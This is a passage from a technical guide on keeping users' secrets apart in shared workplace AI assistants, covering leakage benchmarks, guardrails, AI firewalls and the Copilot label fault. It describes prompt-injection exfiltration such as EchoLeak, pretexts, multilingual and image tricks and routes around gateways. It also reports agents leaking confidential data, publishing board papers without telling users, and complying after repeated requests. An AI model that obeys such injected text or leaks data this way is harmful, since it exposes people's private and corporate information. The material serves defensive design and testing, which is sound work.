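Costa and colleagues guarantee only that secrets don't flow directly into data that an attacker can read. An attacker who can see which tools the agent uses, or in what order, may still learn something without reading any message text. For example, if the agent books a visit to Dan's factory only when the acquisition memo confirms the deal, an attacker who sees the booking can infer that the deal is confirmed. Preventing all such leaks would mean forbidding almost any visible action after the agent has read a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. Their guarantee also doesn't cover leaks through timing.

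Bhatt and colleagues propose participant-aware access control. A model that never receives the revenue figure can't encode it in a date or let it influence a booking. This protects data better than checking the finished draft, and it suits tasks such as email replies, where the software knows the recipients before it searches.

A recipient check would not have been enough against EchoLeak. The employee was asking a question for their own use, so the check would have allowed any data they could read. The stolen data went to an image address that nobody had listed as a recipient. Information-flow control can block that transfer, but only if the software treats loading an image as sending data. In its basic form, FIDES checks tool calls but not answers shown to the user, so it could miss an image in an answer. A company should therefore check answers before displaying them and stop the browser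 from loading outside images in them.

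## How far a model can be trusted to keep users' secrets apart

Writing "Only Alice and Carol may see the salary table" into the model's instructions takes a minute, whereas permission filters, delegated tokens and data labels all take engineering work. Many companies will therefore use such instructions even though the model may not follow them every time, so it matters how often they fail.

How far a model can be trusted to keep users' secrets apart depends partly on the rule it has to follow. Some rules are lists of names, which ordinary software could check, while others depend on what is appropriate in a particular situation.

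### When the rule is a list of names

Yang and colleagues, who pointed out that chat models have no separate role for each user, also built a test called Muses-Bench. In its access-control part, the model being tested guards a restricted resource such as a salary database. It must give the full content to the people listed in its instructions and refuse everyone else. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, plays the staff, who have different jobs, temperaments and attitudes to security. The 216 scenarios last up to ten rounds and include plain requests, false claims of authorisation, pressure and role-play.

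Each model gets two scores:

privacy = 100 × (1 − unauthorised people given access ÷ all unauthorised people)

utility = 100 × (authorised people given the content ÷ all authorised people)

A model that refuses everyone scores 100 for privacy and 0 for utility, so a high privacy score means little by itself. The table applies the scores of four of the 26 models to a hypothetical company where 100 unauthorised and 900 authorised people ask for its salary table.

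| Model | Privacy | Utility | Wrongly given access, of 100 | Wrongly denied, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 | 0.1 | 356 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 1.9 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 8.9 | 143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 22.7 | 23 |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never gives the data to the wrong person, but it also withholds the data from about two in five of the people entitled to it. GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download, does well on both measures, so a model can protect the data without refusing so many of these people. Even so, a simple program that checked each person's verified identity against the access list would score 100 on both.

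The privacy score can also make leaks look rarer than they are, because it averages over people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly gave access to about 22% of unauthorised people, but at least one unauthorised person got access in 36% of conversations. On the other hand, the score counts any reply that grants access as a violation, even if the reply contains no secret.

Models usually become worse at protecting secrets as a conversation continues. Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate rose from 0.3% in the first round to 8.9% in the tenth, so a company that tested it only with single questions would have thought it nearly perfect. In one conversation, the older Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, then revealed a secret session ID after the user invented a pretext, while still describing direct access as forbidden.

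A model's ability to keep secrets also depends on who else is in the conversation. GPT-5.2 scored a perfect 100 for privacy in the main test. When Yang and colleagues reran the same scenarios with only one person talking to the model, it leaked secrets in 32% of the attackers' conversations and its utility score rose from 60.3 to 99.5, so it was more forthcoming with everyone. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score instead rose, from 78.3 to 89.6. People will use a company assistant both alone and in groups, so a good score in one setting is weak evidence of how the model will do in the other.

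### Clearer policies and an outside gate

A company might try to fix this with a more carefully written policy. Yang and colleagues tested a version of that idea on a different task, in which several people give the model conflicting instructions and it must follow the most senior person's. They added a verified register of everyone's identity, role and authority, and a procedure for resolving conflicts.

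Accuracy rose from 60.2% to 67.5% for Qwen3-30B but fell from 73.7% to 68.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes for GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini were too small to distinguish from chance.

Yang and colleagues also tried a gate outside the model that removed junior people's requests before the model saw them. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 49.5% to 64.8%. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 60.3% to 55.2%, though that drop could be due to chance. They suggest that the gate can also remove context the model needs.

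These tests measured how well models followed instructions, not whether they leaked secrets. They suggest that a longer policy can confuse a model, but they aren't evidence against checking permissions outside the model, because the gate removed some requests and left the model to carry out the rest, whereas a document filter removes the secret itself.

### When no list can state the rule

Suppose Bob emails Alice in HR that he can't work from 10 to 11 on Tuesday because of a hospital appointment. Carol then asks the assistant when Bob is free. The assistant should tell her that he is busy from 10 to 11 without saying why. An ACL on the email can't produce that answer, because it either lets Carol learn about the hospital or keeps the assistant from using the email when it answers her, in which case it could book a meeting at the wrong time.

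Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity explains why giving Carol the reason is wrong. Under this theory, whether a disclosure is proper depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the conditions under which it is passed on. Bob's hospital appointment is suitable for HR's leave records but not for an answer about meeting times, so it isn't secret or public in itself.

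*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can make such judgements in office tasks. In each of 125 invented cases, an agent searches emails, chats and calendars, then writes to someone on a user's behalf. It normally finds four facts the recipient needs and four they shouldn't get, and it isn't told which are which. For example, a progress report to Carol might need the number of new staff but not a colleague's medical history.

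The nine models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5, Grok-3, Qwen-2.5 32B, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The share of cases with at least one improper disclosure ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. Grok-3 also disclosed the largest share of the sensitive facts, at 26.7%.

DeepSeek-R1's low figure has the same weakness as a high privacy score in Muses-Bench, because the model passed on only 53.1% of the facts that recipients needed. GPT-5 passed on 93.0% and made an improper disclosure in 27.8% of cases. Models that passed on more useful facts tended to leak more, but the correlation was only about 0.4. That leaves most of the variation unexplained, so a more helpful model won't necessarily leak more.

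Agents leaked more when writing to a superior than to a subordinate, and generally less when writing to outsiders. They seem to detect the boundary between the company and outsiders more easily than the finer boundaries within the company, which matter most for a shared assistant.

Users can make leaks more likely without meaning to. Asking GPT-5 to be thorough raised its violation rate. When the user also listed places to look, the rate nearly doubled, and the agent passed on fewer of the facts the recipient needed.

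Privacy instructions helped a little. A general warning to withhold sensitive information cut GPT-5's violation rate from 27.8% to 21.3%, but the share of needed facts it passed on also fell, from 93.0% to 81.0%. When asked to consider the sender's and recipient's roles before acting, GPT-5 had a violation rate of 22.1% and passed on slightly more of the needed facts, 84.9%.

Some of these violations are debatable. Human reviewers agreed with the labels marking facts as needed or sensitive in 82.5% to 95.0% of cases, and the model that scored the answers agreed with people 83% to 91% of the time. The scores are therefore too imprecise to distinguish models a few points apart, but a gap as large as that between GPT-5 and Grok-3 is probably real.

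### Several users of one system

The agent in CI-Work serves one user at a time. *PiSAs*, the benchmark that found more leaks when agents shared a memory, covers teams that use the same system. Each of its 265 scenarios labels facts by whether the task requires them and which users may know them, because a fact can be useful for a task and still reach the wrong person. The tasks include assigning work, scheduling events and planning a patient's discharge from hospital, and all of them can be completed correctly without revealing anything improperly.

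The researchers tested Kimi-K2.5, Kimi-K3, Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.8-Max, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, all with a strong instruction to protect privacy. They compared one agent that could see everything with systems that gave each user a separate agent. The table shows results for the two newest models without stored memory. In the rows for separate agents, the agents exchanged messages directly.

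| Model and design | Improper facts used | Restricted facts that reached the wrong user | Needed facts found | Tasks done correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, one agent | 19.3% | All, by definition | 90.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, separate agents | 11.9% | 13.1% | 69.4% | 41.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, one agent | 40.3% | All, by definition | 98.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, separate agents | 11.4% | 10.2% | 67.5% | 71.1% |

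Separating the agents reduced leaks, partly because the agents shared less information overall. But they still sent each other information that the receiving agent's user wasn't supposed to see, because the model controlled what went into each message.

Across all designs and models, 79.6% to 100% of runs failed in some way. This range sounds worse than it is, because a run failed if it leaked anything or missed a needed fact. A single agent always failed, because the benchmark treats everything it holds as exposed to all its users. The percentages for improper facts are also on the high side, since a fact counted if it came up in any of three runs. They cover material the agent gathered for its decision, which might not appear in its final answer.

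GPT-5.6 Sol reliably ignored personal facts that had nothing to do with the task, but it often used private ones that seemed connected to it. Working as a single agent, it used only 0.2% of the unrelated facts. It used 35.7% of the private details attached to a useful fact, such as the hospital appointment that explained Bob's absence, and 42.9% of the facts that seemed relevant but shouldn't have affected the decision.

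### Leaks hidden behind a clean answer

When agents work together, their messages to each other may contain far more information than the task requires, even if the final answer is harmless. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested for this in 1,000 invented scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario had 29 sensitive fields, but the task needed only three. A coordinating agent passed work to a second agent, and the paper counted a leak whenever a sensitive field the task didn't need appeared in a message, stored memory or the final answer.

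The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Final answers leaked data in 27.2% of 4,979 runs, and messages between the agents leaked data in 68.8%. In 41.7% of runs, data leaked inside the system but not in the final answer.

Checking only final answers would miss about 61% of the runs that leaked in El Yagoubi and colleagues' study. They say it misses 41.7% of violations, which is too low because 41.7% is a share of all runs, and only 68.9% of runs leaked anywhere (41.7 ÷ 68.9 ≈ 61%).

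An unneeded field in a message between agents may never reach a person. If both agents work only for Alice and the system deletes their messages, the harm may be small. The field leaks across users if the second agent serves Bob, or if the message goes into a log or memory that he can search.

In a smaller test without attackers, privacy instructions cut leaks in final answers from 48% to 19%, but leaks in the system's internal messages only from 31% to 29%. In a separate trial of 120 scenarios, software that masked unneeded fields in messages and memory cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. The software had a list of the fields each task needed, which a company would have to write for its own tasks.

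The five models are now old, so these percentages may not describe current systems. *PiSAs* found the same kind of leak, though less often, in messages between much newer agents.

### Better models, same uncertainty

Newer models are often better at keeping users' secrets apart. In *PiSAs*, when separate agents exchanged messages directly, Kimi-K2.5 used 47.5% of the improper facts and Kimi-K3 used 19.7%. Kimi-K3 also completed more tasks correctly.

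An upgrade can also replace one kind of mistake with another. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the share of unauthorised people given access in Muses-Bench fell from 22.7% to 8.9%, but the share of authorised people denied the content rose from 2.5% to 15.9%. Upgrading would therefore have changed the access policy of any company that relied on the model for access control.

How often a model leaks secrets also depends on the software around it. In *CoSec*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested 13 combinations of models and agent programs on 208 scenarios in which an agent represents one person in several groups and has memory, files and tools. The best combination, Gemini 3.1 Pro in a program called OpenClaw, leaked protected information in 29.3% of scenarios. The same model in another program, Hermes, leaked it in 68.3%. The worst combination, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash in Hermes,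 leaked it in 96.2%.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy in Muses-Bench, but it leaked in 41.4% of these CoSec scenarios in one program and 55.3% in another. The two tests are too different to compare directly, and every CoSec scenario includes an attack. Still, the gap is a good reason not to assume that a model that refuses well in a chat will protect secrets equally well when it works with files and tools.

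Agents also had trouble when the groups changed. Chen and colleagues classified 795 such failures. In 29.9% of them, the agent carried on with an earlier job or memory after the rules changed, and in 19.4% it kept treating someone as authorised after their access ended. A written reminder about group boundaries cut DeepSeek 4.1 Flash's leak rate in OpenClaw from 82.7% to 58.7%. The reminder made no difference in Hermes, where the agent sometimes refused at first but complied after repeated requests.

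A recent test without an attacker had similar results. The security company Cyberhaven asked agents to publish a report on six months of product performance and gave them files that included confidential board papers and customer data. The agents made confidential information public in 87 of 100 runs, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026). They had often identified the information as confidential.

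A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *資安研究曝 AI Agent 執勤漏洞 近九成測試恐洩露機密* (2026), names the models as DeepSeek, Claude, Kimi K3, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-6.1. The three with downloadable weights leaked in 57 of 60 runs, which leaves 30 of 40 for the other two. Cyberhaven sells data-security software and tested only one task at one invented company, so the 87% doesn't show how often agents leak in general. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that an agent will protect a secret just because it recognises it.

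Better training can lower all these rates, and so can training a model to answer according to the user's role. But whether the model reveals a secret still depends on how it interprets the conversation, and the same model can behave differently after ten rounds, in a group or in another program. Even if a model leaks in none of 216 independent test scenarios, its true leak rate could still be as high as about 1.4%, at the 95% confidence level.

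### Where a model's judgement is useful

The company has no good reason to rely on the model to protect the salary table, because it already has a list of who may read the table. But it can't list in advance every detail, such as Bob's hospital appointment, that would be improper to include in an answer, and blocking all his emails would make the assistant useless for scheduling. A model that usually leaves out the reason Bob is unavailable is better than software that copies the whole email.

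GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.2% disclosure rate for unrelated personal facts suggests that a model can also keep most irrelevant private material out of an answer, which an ACL can't do when the reader has permission to open the file. It makes sense to use this ability after the permission checks, so that if the model repeats something tactless, the recipients were at least allowed to read it.

Some of these judgements can become ordinary permission checks. If the calendar stores "busy, 10 to 11" separately from the reason, the assistant can look up the busy time for Carol without ever receiving the reason. *PiSAs* tested something similar by giving the model a cleaned version of each useful fact and a warning on the private version, and violations fell substantially. Somebody has to separate the facts beforehand, which is easy for a calendar but much harder for years of email.

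How far to trust the model with what remains should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A company might accept an assistant that occasionally mentions why a colleague is away, but not one that occasionally publishes board papers. When more is at stake, a person should review the text before it goes out, and the agent shouldn't decide when to ask for that review. In 69 of Cyberhaven's 87 leaks, the agent never raised the confidential material with the user, and in 54 it published before the user had replied. Software can instead hold all text that is about to leave the company until someone approves it.

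## Designing guardrails and AI firewalls

Guardrails check messages for problems that access controls can't detect, such as hidden instructions in Dan's email or a customer's card number that Bob has just pasted into the chat. An ACL only records permissions, such as whether Bob may read the salary table. A person can review the riskiest messages, but nobody has time to read every one, so guardrails check most messages. An AI firewall applies guardrails to everyone's traffic in one place.

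### From a harm to a check

Guardrail products come with checks for the harms their makers had in mind. A company gets more from them if it starts with one harm of its own and works through five steps:

1. State the harm as an event that a tester could recognise. "A card number leaves the company in an email" is clear enough to test, while "unsafe output" isn't.
2. Choose the checkpoint: the user's input, the retrieved text, the tool call or the output. It has to come before the harm, at a point where the software still has the information the decision needs.
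3. Choose the check. If a record settles the question, look it up. A classifier or a model is worth its errors only when the answer depends on what the text means.
4. Set the threshold on the company's own traffic.
5. Decide what happens when the check finds something, and what happens when the check isn't running.

| Harm | Checkpoint | Check | On a hit | If the check is down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
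| Bob pastes a card number into a prompt | Input | Pattern rule | Block and explain | Refuse prompts to outside models |
| Dan's email contains hidden instructions | Retrieved text | Small classifier | Leave the email out and tell Carol | Let the agent read but not act |
| An agent sends a confidential file outside the company | Tool call | Action policy | Block | Block |
| A customer-service assistant gives medical advice | Output | Model judge | Send a standard reply | Pass the customer to a person |

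*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) describes how Uber introduces rules for its customer-facing agents. A new policy first runs in "shadow mode", evaluating a sample of real messages without blocking any. Engineers review the cases where it disagrees with the current policy. The two policies can both be wrong when they agree, so to measure errors, a stronger model evaluates real messages without access to the guardrail's decisions. Reviewers then check the cases where that model and the guardrail disagree, and a sample of those where they agree.

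### Five kinds of check

A pattern rule searches for text in a known format. To find payment card numbers, it can look for 16 digits and verify the check digit, which rules out about nine in ten random numbers. The rule runs in well under a millisecond and costs almost nothing to run, but it misses a number spelled out in words. Liu and colleagues tested a pattern rule that blocked answers containing short runs of source text. It eliminated copied passages of 20 tokens, but an attacker who asked three questions, adapting each to the previous answers, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts.

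Data-loss-prevention (DLP) rules restrict where labelled data can go. If someone labels a file "Confidential", the rule checks the label instead of the words, so paraphrasing doesn't affect it. The rule doesn't protect unlabelled files. A label also doesn't list who may read the file, so a rule that excludes confidential files from the assistant excludes them for both Alice and Bob.

A small classifier is a model trained to answer one yes-or-no question. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, which comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters, labels text as benign or malicious. It can process only 512 tokens at a time, so a 10,000-token report must be split into 20 pieces. If each harmless piece had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the classifier would flag 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of harmless reports of that length. The pieces should also overlap, because the classifier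 may miss an instruction that is split between two of them.

A model judge is a larger language model that checks a message against a written policy. It can apply policies that can't be expressed as patterns, but it usually costs more and takes longer. Pal and colleagues needed 90% of calls to finish within 100 milliseconds, which models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't do consistently because of network and serving delays. They chose an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, that uses only about a tenth of its parameters for each token. The judge writes a single token, "allow" or "block", and about 93% of its input is instructions that stay the same between calls, so the server can keep them in a prompt cache. On one accelerator chip, the median call took 19 to 25 milliseconds, excluding network delay. A smaller model they tried approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests.

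Their judge works from a list of what each agent is for. On their own benchmark, a list of forbidden requests caught 87.2% of attacks but only 14.5% of harmless requests outside the agent's job. A refined list of permitted requests caught 97.0% of the attacks and 93.5% of the harmless requests outside the job. Using both lists raised the share of legitimate messages wrongly blocked from 3.6% to 8.2%. The comparison is biased towards the permitted list, because the benchmark's labels came from the same list that the judge enforced. A permitted list is still a sensible design for an assistant that only books travel, but nobody could write one for a general office assistant.

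An action policy checks a proposed tool call against fixed rules. In the "Command Gate" that Bhattarai and Vu propose, the model selects an action from a finite list and fills in typed fields. Ordinary software then decides whether to allow the action, based on the user's identity, the session and the data's labels. A trusted adapter carries out allowed actions, so the model never writes the real command. *ClawGuard* (2026) describes a system in which the user confirms a set of rules and the software enforces them at every tool call, so the company doesn't have to hire experts to write rules for each deployment. The protection then depends on how well the user checks the rules before confirming them.

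| Check | Typical delay | Cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rule | Under a millisecond | Almost none | The same secret in another form |
| DLP label | A lookup | Labelling the files | Unlabelled files |
| Small classifier | Milliseconds | Low | Attacks unlike its training examples |
| Model judge | Tens of milliseconds to seconds | A model call for each check | Persuasive or unusual text |
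| Action policy | A lookup | Writing rules for each tool | Harm through a permitted action |

### Why an output filter needs the user and the source

Suppose the assistant writes "A junior salesperson earns $48,000 to $55,000". Whether this sentence may appear depends on facts that are not in it.

| Reader | Where the figure came from | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Salary table | Show |
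| Bob | Salary table | Block |
| Bob | Public job advertisement | Show |

The text is identical in all three rows, so a filter that receives only the text must be wrong at least once, however good its classifier is. The filter also needs the reader's verified identity and the list of documents that were in the context. It can then allow the answer only if the reader is on every document's ACL, which is a permission lookup that doesn't need a classifier.

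Such a lookup mostly repeats the one the software made before retrieval. Repeating it is useful if something may have changed in between, for example if Carol added a recipient or two sessions got mixed up. A text filter is still useful for data that hardly anyone should see in an answer, such as passwords and card numbers.

### What bypasses the firewall

A firewall can check only the traffic that passes through it. Agents can also start programs, write files or open their own network connections without going through a gateway. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect and identifies which of them a control can check from each position. The counts below exclude paths whose result depends on the set-up.

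| Position of the control | Paths checked, of 15 | Information it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for tools reached over the network | 1 | Full text of each tool request |
| Gateway for all tools, with other network traffic blocked | 3, and 1 more blocked | Full text of each tool request |
| Permission rules in the agent's own software | 5 | Tool name, details and session |
| Kernel, the core of the operating system | 13 | File paths and network addresses |

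The positions that cover the most paths get the least useful information. A control in the kernel can detect that some program opened a file, but it has no record that the program was working for Bob, so it can't apply Bob's permissions. The number of paths a position covers doesn't measure the share of traffic it covers, since an ordinary office agent may use only two or three of these paths.

Toyoda and colleagues then ran 15 test actions, covering four of the paths, and compared each control's records with what a separate sensor in the kernel observed. Permission rules in the agent's software and a gateway in front of the tools together checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which included file writes, direct network connections and reading credentials, took effect without any check. ActPlane, the kernel control they tested, checked seven actions and missed eight, including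 every tool call, although a control in the kernel could check more than that.

The simplest defense is to remove the paths that an agent doesn't need. For example, an assistant that answers questions about orders doesn't need a command line. When Toyoda and colleagues blocked all network traffic outside the gateway, the two direct connections in the test failed without a classifier having to check them.

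A central firewall makes rules easier to maintain. Uber keeps a separate list of permitted requests for each agent and one shared list of known attacks, so adding an attack pattern found in one agent's traffic to the shared list protects the other agents too. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes a similar setup for tool calls, in which a company defines its rules once and a gateway enforces them.

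### One million requests

Suppose a guardrail screens a million requests in a month, and 100 of them are attacks. If it detects 95% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 1%, it catches 95 attacks and wrongly flags 9,999 of the other 999,900 requests.

| | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 95 | 95 |
| Attacks missed | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | About 1,000 |
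| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 8.7% |
| Review time at 3 minutes an alarm | 505 hours | 55 hours |

At a 1% false positive rate, a reviewer would go through about 106 alarms to find one attack. That rate is a fair assumption because Meta tuned the larger Prompt Guard 2 to it for its own tests, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary of the research.

The 0.1% column probably overstates how many attacks the guardrail would catch. A classifier scores each message, and the guardrail acts on scores above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also lets more attacks through, so a company that reaches 0.1% this way will probably catch fewer than 95.

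Adding more checks increases false alarms if any one of them can raise an alarm. Three independent checks, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would flag almost 3% of harmless requests. Running a second check only on the messages flagged by the first reduces false alarms. Suppose a model judge examines the 10,094 messages that the classifier flagged, confirms 90% of the real attacks and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones. About 86 attacks and 500 false alarms remain, so roughly one alarm in seven is real, and the company pays for about 10,000 judge calls instead of a million. In practice, the judge may misclassify the same unusual messages as the classifier, which would make the gain smaller.

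### Blocking, flagging or asking

At a 1% false-positive rate, blocking every flagged request means 9,999 wrong refusals to stop 95 attacks, or about 105 per attack. This makes sense only if stopping one attack justifies refusing that many legitimate requests from colleagues. It may well do so for an agent that can pay suppliers, but not for one that answers questions from the handbook. At a 0.1% rate, there are about 11 wrong refusals per attack stopped.

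Flagging lets a message through and records it for later review. It suits harms that the company can reverse, but it can't recover a secret that has already left the company. It can also reveal an employee who repeatedly probes the assistant.

Asking the user to confirm an action works when the user is the likely victim. If a classifier flags Dan's email as suspicious, Carol can say whether she meant the assistant to search her finance files for him. If Bob is the one trying to get the salary table, asking him to confirm is pointless. Confirmation requests also have to be rare, or people will stop reading them.

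A refusal can also reveal information. Toyoda and colleagues cite an attack called causality laundering, which extracts information from a system's denial of a request. If Bob isn't entitled to know that an acquisition memo exists, the system should give him the same reply it gives when a search finds nothing.

### When the check isn't running

A guardrail that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. During that time, the firewall can either "fail closed", which stops the traffic, or "fail open", which lets it through unchecked. Failing open is less disruptive for users, but it gives an attacker a reason to overload the guardrail and send a malicious message once it has stopped working.

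The choice can differ by type of request. If the classifier for hidden instructions goes down, Bob can still ask about the handbook, because the permission checks don't depend on the classifier. The firewall can hold payments, deletions and messages to outsiders until the classifier is back.

Messages that are too long for the guardrail to check also cause a small disruption to service. At Uber, 2.1% of production prompts exceed the guardrail's length limit, and the guardrail rejects them before processing them. At that rate, a company with 10,000 requests a day would have 210 rejections a day, probably more than its false alarms. Letting long messages through unchecked would be worse, since an attacker could pad a malicious message to avoid the check.

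A guardrail can also be running but ineffective, for instance if it starts before loading its policy. Before each test, Toyoda and colleagues sent one action that the policy had to deny, and they began only after the guardrail had refused it and recorded the refusal. A company can run the same check after every restart and update.

### Other languages and images

Attackers can choose the language in which a guardrail is weakest. Liu and colleagues cite a multilingual judge that blocked English attempts to extract data but let through 7.5% of the leakage in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili. Meta trained the larger Prompt Guard 2 model on attacks in several languages and recommends the smaller one for English text. A company with offices in six countries should set and test thresholds in each of its languages. Translating everything into English first adds delay and may lose the phrase that made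 a message suspicious.

Images can bypass a text filter. Bhattarai and Vu describe a user who sends a picture of a forbidden request with the innocent message "can you help with the assignment in this photo?" The filter checks only the message, so it misses the request that the model reads in the picture. Guardrails therefore have to check everything the model can read, including text in images and attached files.

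### Logs that collect secrets

When a guardrail blocks a message containing a card number and saves that message, the card number ends up in the log. If a data loss prevention (DLP) rule logs the full text of everything it catches, the log collects the sensitive data that the rule was meant to protect.

An AI firewall's errors are hard to find when its logs leave out the prompts and answers. Palo Alto Networks (2026) explains that the logs its firewall sent to security teams contained a verdict such as "blocked" but neither text, so an analyst could hardly tell whether an alarm was false. Its February 2026 release adds a link to the session. This is a good compromise if the session text has its own access rules and the system checks the analyst's permission each time they open it.

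Uber's routine records hold the decision, the agent, the policy version and the delay, but not the message. When engineers need text to improve a rule, they keep a sample, remove or redact what they can, restrict access and delete the sample on a fixed schedule. Replacing a secret with an ordinary hash is not enough for short values, because anyone with the log could, for example, hash every salary from $20,000 to $200,000 and look for a match.

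### LlamaFirewall

LlamaFirewall is an open-source set of checks from Meta. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues say Meta uses it in production. Its PyPI package description, *LlamaFirewall*, lists four main parts: Prompt Guard 2, pattern rules, a model judge called AlignmentCheck, and CodeShield, which scans generated code in eight programming languages.

Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* describes an AI travel agent that reads a review site containing hidden instructions to send the user's chat history to an attacker. Prompt Guard scans the page and drops it if the text resembles a known attack. If the page gets through and the agent starts summarising the chat history, AlignmentCheck should detect that this is unrelated to planning a trip and stop the agent. In this example, nothing checks the final web request that would send the data to the attacker. An action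 policy that limits which addresses the agent may contact would protect the data if both earlier checks failed.

The instructions for AlignmentCheck also call for an API key for Together, a company that hosts models. In that set-up, Together receives the agent's steps, including any confidential passages in them. To use the check without sending this data to an outside provider, a company would have to run the judge itself.

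piwheels' *llamafirewall*, a package listing updated in May 2026, still showed version 1.0.3, from 29 May 2025, as the newest version of the software. A year-old attack detector needs testing against recent attacks before a company relies on it.

### NeMo Guardrails and streamed answers

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit in which the operator lists the checks, or "rails", to run on inputs and outputs. Gitpedia, which copies the project's change log, dates version 0.21.0 to 12 March 2026, and version 0.22.0 followed. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for 0.21.0 describe an optional engine that runs checks in parallel. With it, three checks that take 40, 60 and 90 milliseconds delay a message by about 90 milliseconds instead of 190. The same version can check a message without generating an answer, so large test runs need less computation.

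Version 0.22.0 of NVIDIA's guardrail software adds speculative generation, according to its *Release Notes*. The main model starts writing while the input check is still running, and the software discards the answer if the check fails. This hides the delay, but the model must not call any tools until the check passes, because discarding the answer would not undo an action such as sending an email.

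According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, an earlier version, 0.18.0, introduced a cache for guardrail models' verdicts. If a verdict depends on who is asking, the cache has to store it under that user's identity. Otherwise, an "allow" verdict for Alice could release the same text to Bob.

Streaming needs the most care, because many assistants display an answer word by word as the model writes it, while an output check needs a passage long enough to judge. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes a check that runs on blocks of 200 tokens. By default, the user receives each block before the check runs, so if the check finds a violation, the software ends the stream only after the user has received the text. This setting is unsuitable for protecting secrets, since one such as "Alice earns $82,000" takes about ten tokens and can fit in a single block.

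Setting `stream_first` to false makes the software check each block before sending it. With 200-token blocks and a model that writes 50 tokens a second, the user waits about four seconds for the first words, plus the time for the check. Blocks of 50 tokens would cut the wait to about one second, but a 1,000-token answer would then need 20 checks instead of 5.

Each check also covers only the new block and the last 50 tokens of the previous block. If Alice's name is the hundredth token and her salary the three-hundredth, no single check covers both. To catch such combinations, a company has to run a final check on the whole answer before showing any of it.

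### The Copilot label fault of early 2026

Microsoft's data loss prevention (DLP) service for Copilot lets an administrator write rules such as "don't process items labelled Confidential". Copilot then leaves the contents of those files and emails out of its answers, though the items may still appear among the sources. The rules apply in addition to the usual permission checks, so they can only further restrict what Copilot uses.

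Microsoft's documentation lists several gaps. The label rule doesn't cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025, and policy changes can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. A separate rule, still in preview, blocks prompts that contain data such as card numbers, but it checks only typed text, not uploaded files. For files, the label rule applies only to those in Microsoft's online storage, although Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* announces an extension to files elsewhere, including on the user's own computer.

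In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised confidential emails from users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, even though the emails' labels should have prevented it. The labels and the administrators' rules were correct, but the software didn't apply them. Microsoft's advisory attributed this to a "code issue", according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), and other folders appeared to be unaffected.

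Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft issued its advisory on 3 February and began to deploy a patch within three hours of logging the fault, according to The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*. The fix was still being rolled out to the remaining customers on 19 February. Microsoft hasn't disclosed when the defect first appeared, or how many organisations and emails it affected, TechInformed reports.

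Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, because the emails were the user's own. By that account, no data leaked between users. The incident still mattered because the rule exists to stop confidential text from ending up in new content. If Carol had asked for a summary to send to Dan, it could have included her confidential drafts.

Office365ITPros used a simple test for this fault. It sent an email about an invented "Project Bunny", labelled it Confidential and asked Copilot about the project. The fix had already arrived, and Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the contents. The same test in January would have exposed the fault, but only if it had covered the right folder. A company should therefore put a labelled item in each type of location the rule is meant to cover and ask the AI about every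 item after each update.

### Whether a guardrail can be a security boundary

Bhattarai and Vu argue that only a deterministic control can be a security boundary. A boundary must hold even when an attacker chooses the text, and a learned guardrail processes the same text as the model it protects, so an attacker can write text that fools both. They compare this with SQL injection, in which a database runs text entered in a web form as a command. Keyword filters reduced these attacks, but sending commands and data to the database separately fixed the underlying problem.

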